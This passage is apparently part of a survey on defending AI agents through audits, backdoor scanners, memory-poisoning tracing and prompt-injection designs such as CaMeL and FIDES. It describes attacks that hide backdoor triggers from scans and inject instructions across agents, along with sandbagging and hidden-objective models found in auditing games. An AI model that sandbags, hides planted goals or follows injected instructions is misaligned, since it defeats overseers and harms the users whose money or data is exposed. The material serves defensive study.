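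In this monitoring method, the cloud operator captures every request and reply outside the Provider's own code and separately reads the database. Software then checks that each successful request produced exactly the right change in the database and that each access decision followed the owner's policy. If no matching change appears within 100 milliseconds, the software raises an alarm.

Their auditing method needs only ordinary user accounts. In each cycle, the auditor makes four requests with known correct answers:

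- register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse;
- register an agent, revoke it, and try to reach it;
- connect two agents whose policies forbid contact;
- connect two agents whose policies allow it.

Let *δ* be the length of a cycle, *m* the number of checks in it, *α* the probability that the Provider attacks any given request, and *q* the probability that a check detects an attack on it. Then:

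> expected time to detection = *δ* ÷ (1 − (1 − *αq*)^*m*)

Laws and colleagues set the cycle to 15 seconds, had the Provider corrupt 30% of requests, and assumed that a check always detects an attack on it. Three of the four checks were relevant to the attacks in the test, so the formula gives about 23 seconds. (It counts whole cycles. For an attack that starts at a random point in a cycle, the dwell-time formula gives half a cycle less, or about 15 seconds.)

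| | Continuous monitoring | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | The cloud operator | Any user |
| What it requires | Complete traffic records and a trusted view of the database | Accounts that look ordinary |
| Detections in the test | Every injected attack, after a brief delay | In line with the expected 3.6 in the first minute |
| Throughput compared with plain SAGA | About 95% | About 85% |

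The audits did well partly because the attacker corrupted requests so often. If the Provider corrupted only 1% of requests, the expected time to detection would rise to more than eight minutes, while the monitor would still catch each corrupted request as it occurred. The auditing figures also depend on the Provider attacking everyone at the same rate. A Provider that attacked only one customer's agents would answer all of another customer's checks correctly. Laws and colleagues advise auditors to imitate normal users in their software, network and timing, because a Provider that recognises an audit can behave properly until it ends.

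Monitoring depends on complete records, and a tamper-evident log cannot show that records are complete. As a partial safeguard, Laws and colleagues suggest requiring the Provider to hand over the keys to its encrypted traffic. If it withholds or falsifies a key, the monitor can't decode the affected traffic and treats that as a compromise. Neither method detects a Provider that follows every rule but secretly copies users' email addresses and passwords. The researchers also tested a design that prevents many of the attacks by making several copies of the Provider agree on each step, but it ran at roughly 1% of SAGA's normal throughput on the most common requests.

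### From a harmful action back to a memory entry

Some audits start because somebody has noticed harm. If a supplier complains that a payment never arrived, the invoice company needs to find which of its thousands of notes caused the money to go elsewhere. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rank an agent's memories by how likely they are to have caused the harm.

The auditor starts with the request that went wrong, the agent's harmful response and the memories the agent retrieved. For each retrieved memory, the software runs the request again without it and measures how much less harmful the new response is. A separate test checks the whole store for entries that contradict others on the same subject. The final score weights the reruns at 60% and the contradictions at 40%, and the auditor deletes the entries with the highest scores.

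Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants malicious records through normal requests. In one task, the records made an agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the other, they made a shopping agent buy the attacker's chosen product when a customer asked for a toothbrush. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Task and model | Before the audit | After, reruns only | After, contradictions only | After, both |
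|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random had little effect. But the combined result is sensitive to the weights. With 40% or 80% of the weight on the reruns instead of 60%, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time. Tan and colleagues chose the best weight using the same tasks they report, and a company wouldn't have such results when choosing its own. They also mainly measure the attack's success, so their figures don't show how many genuine memories the audit deleted.

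The method fails abruptly when too much of the memory is malicious. On the question task, it removed the attack completely from GPT-4o when 20% of the records were malicious, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 60% of the time because the malicious records had begun to reinforce each other. If either of two records is enough to cause the harm, removing one changes nothing, so the reruns identify neither as malicious. In the measure that Gao and colleagues use for pairs of records, the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The two records are also consistent with each other, which makes contradictions harder to find. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory in such cases.

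The audit also depends on somebody recognising the harm. In the experiments, the scoring rule defined a successful attack in advance, such as a purchase of the attacker's product. The invoice company would have to establish for itself that a payment was fraudulent, and until the supplier complained, it would not know which request to rerun. It would also need a log of the retrieved notes or a way to reconstruct the retrieval.

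### Scanning a model for backdoors

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually has neither the trigger nor an example of the harm, so scanners look for signs that a trigger leaves in the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three such signs. Backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the text used to poison them when given only the markers that structure a chat. When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much more predictable. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

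The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, extracts suspicious phrases, and ranks them by these signs. It needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a provider cannot use it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner was less reliable with backdoors whose output varies, such as those that produce insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

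Some triggers may not appear in memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A search that begins with memorised text would have very little relevant text to use, although this tested only the scanner's starting assumption and not the complete scanner.

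In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly the changed early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. Clean fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, so Khilar compares each score with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

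The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A simple defence, deleting that token from incoming prompts, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to an average of 5% on six backdoored models. In a separate test, training the models further on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

Khilar then took the attacker's role and defeated the method by adding a penalty for a high score to the training process. This hid the trigger from the scan in every test, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network, so a scanner that reported several candidates might have found it, but it would also have raised more false alarms. The experiments used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. Because the method examines only what fine-tuning changed, it would also miss a backdoor already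 present in the original model.

### What the undetectability proofs leave possible

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by inspecting a model's weights, however much scanning improves. The white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues defeats any efficient inspection, though only for certain simple models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a large class of deep feedforward networks can be backdoored so that their weights have nearly the same probability distribution as those of honest models. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the two apart by examining the weights. The limit on runtime monitors also applies to these audits. If the total variation distance between the two distributions were 0.01, an audit that wrongly flagged 1% of honest models could catch at most 2%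 of backdoored ones.

In these proofs, the attacker builds the model or controls the randomness in its training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples has less power. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs trigger the backdoor and affects training only through the labels on the examples. If training installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

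Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither side did better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

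An auditor who has the weights but no labelled examples of triggered inputs still has to find some, and an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko used an existing search method to generate candidates for triggers made of several phrases that must all appear. The search needed few or no extra examples for one or two phrases, and more for three to eight. With ten phrases, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

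The proofs mean that a clean scan cannot certify a model as safe, but it can still lower the risk. Suppose 1% of the models a company might download have a backdoor, half of those backdoors are undetectable, and a scanner catches 88% of the rest without false alarms. A clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.56%. An auditor can easily check a positive result by putting the suspected trigger in a prompt and seeing what happens.

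Scanning also limits who can attack successfully. A dishonest developer can add Khilar's penalty during training, but someone who publishes poisoned web pages can't. A scan is therefore less useful to a company that buys a model from a firm it doesn't trust than to a company worried about poisoned training data.

### Teams that search for planted behaviour

A dishonest developer could also plant a general tendency with no trigger phrase, such as a bias towards one country's interests. To measure how well auditors find such behaviour, researchers run *auditing games*, in which one team plants it and another searches for it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

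The auditors did much worse in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute tried to find models that *sandbag*, or perform below their real ability on a test. The red team produced five models. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had the models' files, the test results and a weaker model they knew to be honest.

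For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, largely because the distracting habits looked suspicious. After another 80 person-hours with training allowed, they classified two of the five correctly. One team's results on five models are not enough to establish an error rate, but the false positives matter because a company might reject a good model because of such an audit.

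Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not admit to it. Examples include always praising Anthropic's researchers and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

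| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Another model that starts varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model that prompts the suspect to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that pushes the suspect's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Asking the right questions helped more than access to the model's internals. When made to write a user's message, the suspect model sometimes invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover the favouritism. The honesty tool lowered the success rate because it produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time on them. Agents also ignored useful tools. One tool let them have the suspect continue a text, but they had to write the text themselves, and in two-thirds of their investigations they never used it.

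The behaviour and the way the researchers planted it affected the results even more than the tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found one behaviour, withholding information that might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. On one model, it found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. An average success rate is therefore a poor value for *q* in the dwell-time formula, because an auditor who repeats the same investigation will keep finding the same behaviours and missing the others. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure false accusations. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might be better both at finding behaviours and at avoiding false accusations.

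Developers can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without finding out which models have it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was unreliable as a detector, but a developer who only wants an accurate test result can still use it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for now, but caution that models whose sandbagging does not depend on a planted password may be harder to correct.

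## Design constraints that limit an attack nobody detects

If an audit misses a planted behaviour and a monitor misses the payment it causes, the company can still limit the damage with a *design constraint*, a restriction built into the system that holds whether or not anyone detects the attack. Suppose the payment tool cannot send more than €5,000 in total to an account until someone has confirmed it by phone. A forged letter about a new bank account would then cost the company at most €5,000, however long the fraud went unnoticed. The restriction would also delay an honest supplier's larger payment until somebody phoned.

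Rewording an attack doesn't help it get past designs that track where data came from, as long as their rules are correct, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ten defences against a language model that rewrote prompt injections over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, one of the classifiers Liu tested, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. DRIFT, which limits an agent's actions but also uses a language model to judge suspicious instructions, let through 2.6% of the fixed attacks and 6.4% of the rewritten ones.

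### A plan that the invoice cannot change

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models, one that plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), adds labels and rules to this split.

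Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Norvik. The planning model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. Before anything opens the invoice, it writes a short program:

```
invoice = open_latest_invoice("Norvik")
amount  = extract("total due", invoice)
account = look_up_account("Norvik")
send_payment(account, amount)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs these lines. For the second line, it passes the invoice to the other model, the *quarantined* model, which returns a number. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a wrong amount and cannot add a line to the program.

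A wrong amount could still be expensive, so the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Any value calculated from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | The employee's request | Trusted |
| Account number | The supplier register | Trusted |
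| Amount | The invoice, through the quarantined model | Untrusted |

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule, which forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the false amount, but also every genuine payment, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The company would need a looser rule, such as one that accepts an untrusted amount if it matches a purchase order.

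Writing the plan in advance also allows a system to enforce rules that no runtime monitor can, such as a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. CaMeLoT models every path the plan could take and checks the rule on each one before any tool runs. If a path lacks the confirmation step, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The check treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

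### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, CaMeL gave the best protection overall. It also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent divides each task among several specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and setup. They used CaMeL without any rules about labels, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan.

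| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, an employee asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the applicant database contains a hidden instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the text as data. But the coordinator then pastes the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user and also emails the applicants' details to an outsider. The extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through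 separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL makes tasks harder partly because the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before the tool has produced any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

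### Labels for an agent that plans as it goes

An agent can also use labels without fixing its whole plan in advance. In FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses each step after completing the previous one. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 1" and gives the model only the name. The model can pass the stored text to a tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model a question about it.

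The model can also ask to read the text itself. From then on, FIDES treats the model's decisions as untrusted, and two rules limit what it can do:

- A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it is trusted.
- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES can relax the first rule when the isolated model is limited to answering yes or no. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't use it to pass on a new instruction because it is only one bit.

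On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its rules switched off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues dismissed them after reading the records, because the rules had blocked the action, the rules had permitted it, or the attack had changed only the text of an answer.

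The share of tasks completed without an attack shows what this protection costs:

| Type of work | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Using a stronger model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

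Many of the failed banking tasks are ones the design intentionally blocks. They require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the agent may not schedule a payment after reading the file. The invoice assistant would have the same problem unless it took account numbers from the register and only the amount from the invoice.

### Fewer permissions and safer combinations

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes how to enforce this in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The model still receives descriptions of every tool, but the kernel blocks any call the agent has no permission to make. Even if an injection changes what the model tries to do, the attack fails unless the agent already has the permission the attack needs.

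How much work is lost depends on how finely the company can set the permissions. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into a gate that checks every tool call, and compares it with simpler defences on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| Remove tools that the task seems not to need | 58.3% | 11.8% |
| Check each call against the policy (NOMOS) | 70.8% | 0.0% |

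Removing whole tools interferes more with the task and protects less, because it takes away some tools the task needs and leaves others that an attacker can misuse. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text has almost no downside, but 31.9% of attacks still succeed.

Another rule allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing private data and acting on the outside world. An agent with all three can receive a malicious instruction, find something worth stealing and send it out. The invoice assistant has all three. The company could split its work between an agent that reads invoices but has no payment tool and another that pays them without reading them. FIDES's two rules have a similar effect, but they apply to each action, so an agent may have all three abilities as long as it doesn't combine them dangerously.

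Splitting the work among agents does not help if they pass text to each other freely. In the job-applicant attack, the database agent could not send messages and the messaging agent could not open the database, but the data still got out. The rule has to cover the whole group of agents, including the text they send each other.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections that give an agent a new task from those that feed it false information about its own task. Fixing the agent's plan in advance stops only the first kind.

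The simplest case is a false account number. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay a bill from a file that contains both the amount and the payee. If the company's rules allow this, a fraudster who writes the bill chooses who gets the money, and the plan still runs as intended. Taking the account number from the register helps only if the register is correct. If the assistant may update the register from a supplier's letter, a forged letter can add a false number, which later plans will use as trusted data.

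The same problem affects text that an agent writes for people. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. An invoice could also make the assistant tell a manager that the supplier has already confirmed its new account by phone. If the manager approves the payment because of this, the approval step has failed even though no rule was broken.

False information can also determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. An agent that operates a web browser can't know in advance what each page will contain, so its plan needs many alternatives. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), about half of the steps in such plans were fallbacks that a given run never used. An attacker can place a fake button or message on a page to steer the agent into a harmful alternative. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo,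 Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that this worked in 87.8% of 74 tests on a CaMeL-style agent, compared with 90.5% on an agent with no fixed plan.

Zingrillo and colleagues' own design, COBRA, also fixes the websites, actions and values that each branch may use. If the plan needs an important value that no trusted source supplies, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. It blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. They built the benchmark to test COBRA's protections, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks. COBRA cannot check whether the information that selects a branch is true, or limit how many times the agent repeats a permitted action.

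All of these designs depend on someone writing the right rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) points out that if a language model writes the policy during the run, an injection can influence the policy. Fixing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted avoids this, but the policy can still contain ordinary mistakes.

These designs also treat some of their own components as trusted. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an Ars Technica article that describes CaMeL's boundaries as effective "even if an AI component is compromised". That is true for the quarantined model, whose output is labeled untrusted, but not for the planning model. In CaMeLoT, any value that the planning model writes directly into the program counts as trusted, so a backdoored planner could insert the attacker's account number and pass the check. The attacker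 would need to get the trigger into the employee's request or a tool's description, since the planner never reads invoices. A payment tool that compared every account with the register would stop this payment without relying on either model.

### A separate run for each level of secrecy

Labels that follow data can miss a secret that affects only which step comes next. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a plan branches on the quarantined model's answer. An injection makes the answer 1 exactly when a private note contains a 1, so an outsider who sees which branch the agent took learns the note's content. The scheduling assistant leaked the interview the same way through its choice of slot. Pandey and colleagues define eight classes of violation and credit CaMeL with covering five and FIDES with seven, but neither covers this one.

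A monitor limited to one run cannot detect such a leak without false alarms, but running the program differently can prevent it. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens) describes running a separate copy of the program for each level of secrecy. Each copy receives the real inputs at its own level and below, and a default value in place of any more secret input. It may send output only at its own level.

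The scheduling assistant would need two copies. The public copy receives the user's free and busy times with the reasons left blank, and only this copy may write to colleagues. The private copy receives everything and may write only to the user. If the user is busy because of an interview, that reason cannot affect which slot the public copy offers, because the public copy never received it. The public copy also never waits for the private one, so the timing of its messages doesn't reveal the reason either.

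Devriese and Piessens prove that this prevents leaks in every program written in a simple language, and that programs already safe behave as before. The second guarantee assumes that a program always does the same thing with the same inputs, but language models often don't. The public copy might offer slot 10 while the private copy writes slot 11 in the user's diary. To prevent this, the company would have to pass the public copy's choice to the private one.

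Running the copies one after another multiplies the time by roughly the number of levels, while running them in parallel takes more memory instead. In the researchers' browser tests, some programs even ran faster in parallel, because one copy could continue while another waited for data. Running an agent this way would also mean paying for extra model calls. That may be affordable with two levels, but if any combination of ten customers might share data, there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible levels.

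Pandey and colleagues mention that the method also loses any legitimate benefit of the hidden information. For example, the public copy could not deliberately avoid offering a slot straight after a difficult interview, even if the user would want it to. The method is also of little use against invoice fraud, because a copy that received no untrusted text could not determine how much to pay.

Separate runs do not raise an alarm either. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), methods of this type silently change what an unsafe program does instead of detecting the violation. They would protect the company from the leak, but the company might never find out that its assistant had been trying to reveal secrets.

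### Constraints that leave evidence

Other constraints force an attack through a step that leaves a record. If an agent can read its memory only through a logged call, as in some of Leong's experiments, an investigator can see when a poisoned note reached the model. FIDES could provide a similar record for any untrusted text, since the model has to make an explicit call to read it. Legitimate tasks produce the same calls, so the record is more useful for tracing an attack than for detecting one.

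An *update broker* is a separate program that runs under its own account and is the only program that can change a protected part of the state. The invoice assistant could propose a new account number, and the broker would record the proposal and change the register only after checking that a named employee had confirmed it. This would provide a route for approved updates, which the strongest file locks that Chen, Denis and colleagues tested did not. The record of a refused proposal could also be the first sign of an attack. But a broker would add little beyond a log of proposals if it accepted whatever the assistant proposed.

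COBRA applies the same idea to descriptions of tools and websites. When the user approves a description, COBRA stores its hash. If the description later changes, COBRA blocks its use until the user approves the new version. When Zingrillo and colleagues altered approved descriptions in tests, COBRA stopped every attack. Without this protection, at least 55% of the attacks succeeded.

*Decoy data can* reveal a theft that left nothing in the company's logs, once somebody uses the stolen data. The company could add five invented suppliers to a register of 495 real ones, each with an email address that the company monitors and uses for nothing else. If a message arrives at one of these addresses, somebody has probably copied the register.

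If a thief writes to 200 of the 500 suppliers at random, the chance of reaching at least one decoy is about 92%. If the thief wants only one supplier's details, the chance is 1%. A thief who can recognise the invented suppliers will avoid them, and one who sells the register without using it triggers nothing. The company also has to keep its own assistant from writing to the decoys, or it will trigger false alarms. A decoy does not show how the thief got in, so the company would still need its logs and an audit.

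### Weighing protection against lost work

*Learning to Inject* (2026) accepts that a fixed plan stops injections from redirecting an agent, but objects that such designs "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". Some supporters agree that these designs restrict agents but consider the restriction worthwhile. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

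The critics' best evidence comes from open-ended tasks. *ROPE* (2026) tested Progent, a least-privilege system in which a language model writes the permissions for each task. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Progent only slightly lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, from 60.5% to 57.9%. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, with GPT-4o-mini, the share fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, which makes the agent hardly worth running even if it is safe.

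*INFUSE* (2026) also found that Progent reduced completed work by 64% to 75% on three of four models. Its CaMeL-style gate caused a smaller reduction but barely changed the success rate of attacks. The paper adapted both systems to agents that run shell commands and limits its conclusions to those adaptations. Still, the results suggest that copying a design's central idea without the rest of it may not work well.

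There are two replies to the critics. First, CaMeL reduced performance less for the strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve. Second, a security guarantee may not require a fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that its labels control the flow of information in every program written in its language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof does not show how many useful tasks such agents would complete under strict rules.

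Whether a constraint is worth its cost depends mainly on how often attacks arrive and how much each one could take. A constraint pays for itself when:

> share of tasks attacked × fall in attack success × loss per attack > fall in tasks completed × value per task

Suppose each invoice the assistant handles saves €5 of a clerk's time, and each successful fraud costs €4,200. In the NOMOS test, the gate lowered attack success by 46.5 percentage points and task completion by 8.3 points. At those rates, the gate would pay for itself if more than about one invoice in 4,700 contained an attack. If only 1% of attacks succeeded without the gate, that threshold would rise to about one invoice in 100.

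The critics' case therefore gets stronger as models get better at resisting injections, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on its own. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and in a large study the paper cites, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. A company also doesn't have to apply the same limits to all its work. It could let one agent research new suppliers freely, without access to the register or the payment tool, and require a fixed plan only for payments.

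## How a layered defence is measured

A company that applies its strictest limits only to payments relies on monitoring, state checks and audits for the rest of its work. Testing each of these layers separately doesn't establish how well they protect the company together, because attacks that get past one layer may also get past the others.

### A coverage table for the invoice assistant

Suppose the invoice company has four layers:

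- The runtime monitor holds any payment to an account that is not in the supplier register.
- The state check compares the weights, settings and permissions with trusted copies every hour.
- The auditor compares each month's payments with contracts and purchase orders.
- The design constraints make the payment tool take account numbers only from the register, apply the €5,000 cap to accounts that nobody has confirmed by phone, and stop the assistant from editing its own settings.

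The table shows what each layer would achieve if it were the only one.

| Attack | Runtime monitor | State check | Audit | Design constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay another account | Detects in time | Sees nothing | Detects later | Prevents |
| A PDF plants a false account number in the supplier notes | Detects in time | Sees nothing | Detects later | Prevents |
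| A forged letter gets a false account number into the register | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Detects later | Prevents losses above €5,000 |
| An injection raises the payment limit for ten minutes so that a registered supplier's inflated invoice goes through | Sees nothing | Detects later, one time in six | Detects later | Prevents |
| A backdoor makes the assistant slightly overpay a dishonest supplier | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Detects later | Sees nothing |
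| Somebody listens to the encrypted traffic | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Sees nothing |

Half of the 24 cells contain some protection, but that count is a poor measure of how safe the company is. The audit has the most filled cells, five out of six, but in all five it acts only after the money has gone. The state check has only one, partly because the table has no row for an intruder who replaces the installed weights, an attack the state check handles better than the other layers do.

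The protections in two filled cells can also depend on the same data. In the first two rows, the monitor and the payment tool both rely on the register, so a forged letter that corrupts the register gets past both checks. A second monitor that consulted the same register would fill more cells without covering any new attack.

The table is more useful when read by row. A defence's *coverage* is the share of the relevant attacks on which it can give any verdict. Together, these four layers cover five of the six attacks. They stop three of the five before any loss, limit the loss from the fourth, and detect the fifth after the payment.

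### Three layers with the same blind spot

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks are invisible to all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The joint miss rate is:

> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

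That is about fifty times the independent figure, and separate tests of the three layers would give the same results in both cases. The shared blind spot also determines which improvements are worth paying for:

| Defence | Joint miss rate |
|---|---:|
| Three layers with the shared blind spot | 5.01% |
| The same layers, each improved to miss only 6% of attacks | 5.00% |
| A fourth layer added, with the same blind spot | 5.00% |
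| A fourth layer added that independently misses half of all attacks | 2.51% |

The last layer is poor on its own, but it is the only addition that helps, because it can detect some attacks that the others cannot. Phoning a few randomly chosen suppliers could work this way, since it uses evidence from outside the company's records.

### How often real safeguards miss the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap in gates that check an agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 written actions, including 560 that a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

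| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation *ρ* between their misses:

> joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

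The figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges and close to zero between the rules and the judge. Pairing judges from different vendors hardly reduced the overlap. Part of this overlap arises because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates this part at 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the defence. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but any three of the judges would already have stopped every action the new rules caught. Independence from the other layers isn't enough either, since the rule layer missed 53% of a separate set of actions, mostly of kinds the original rules did not target.

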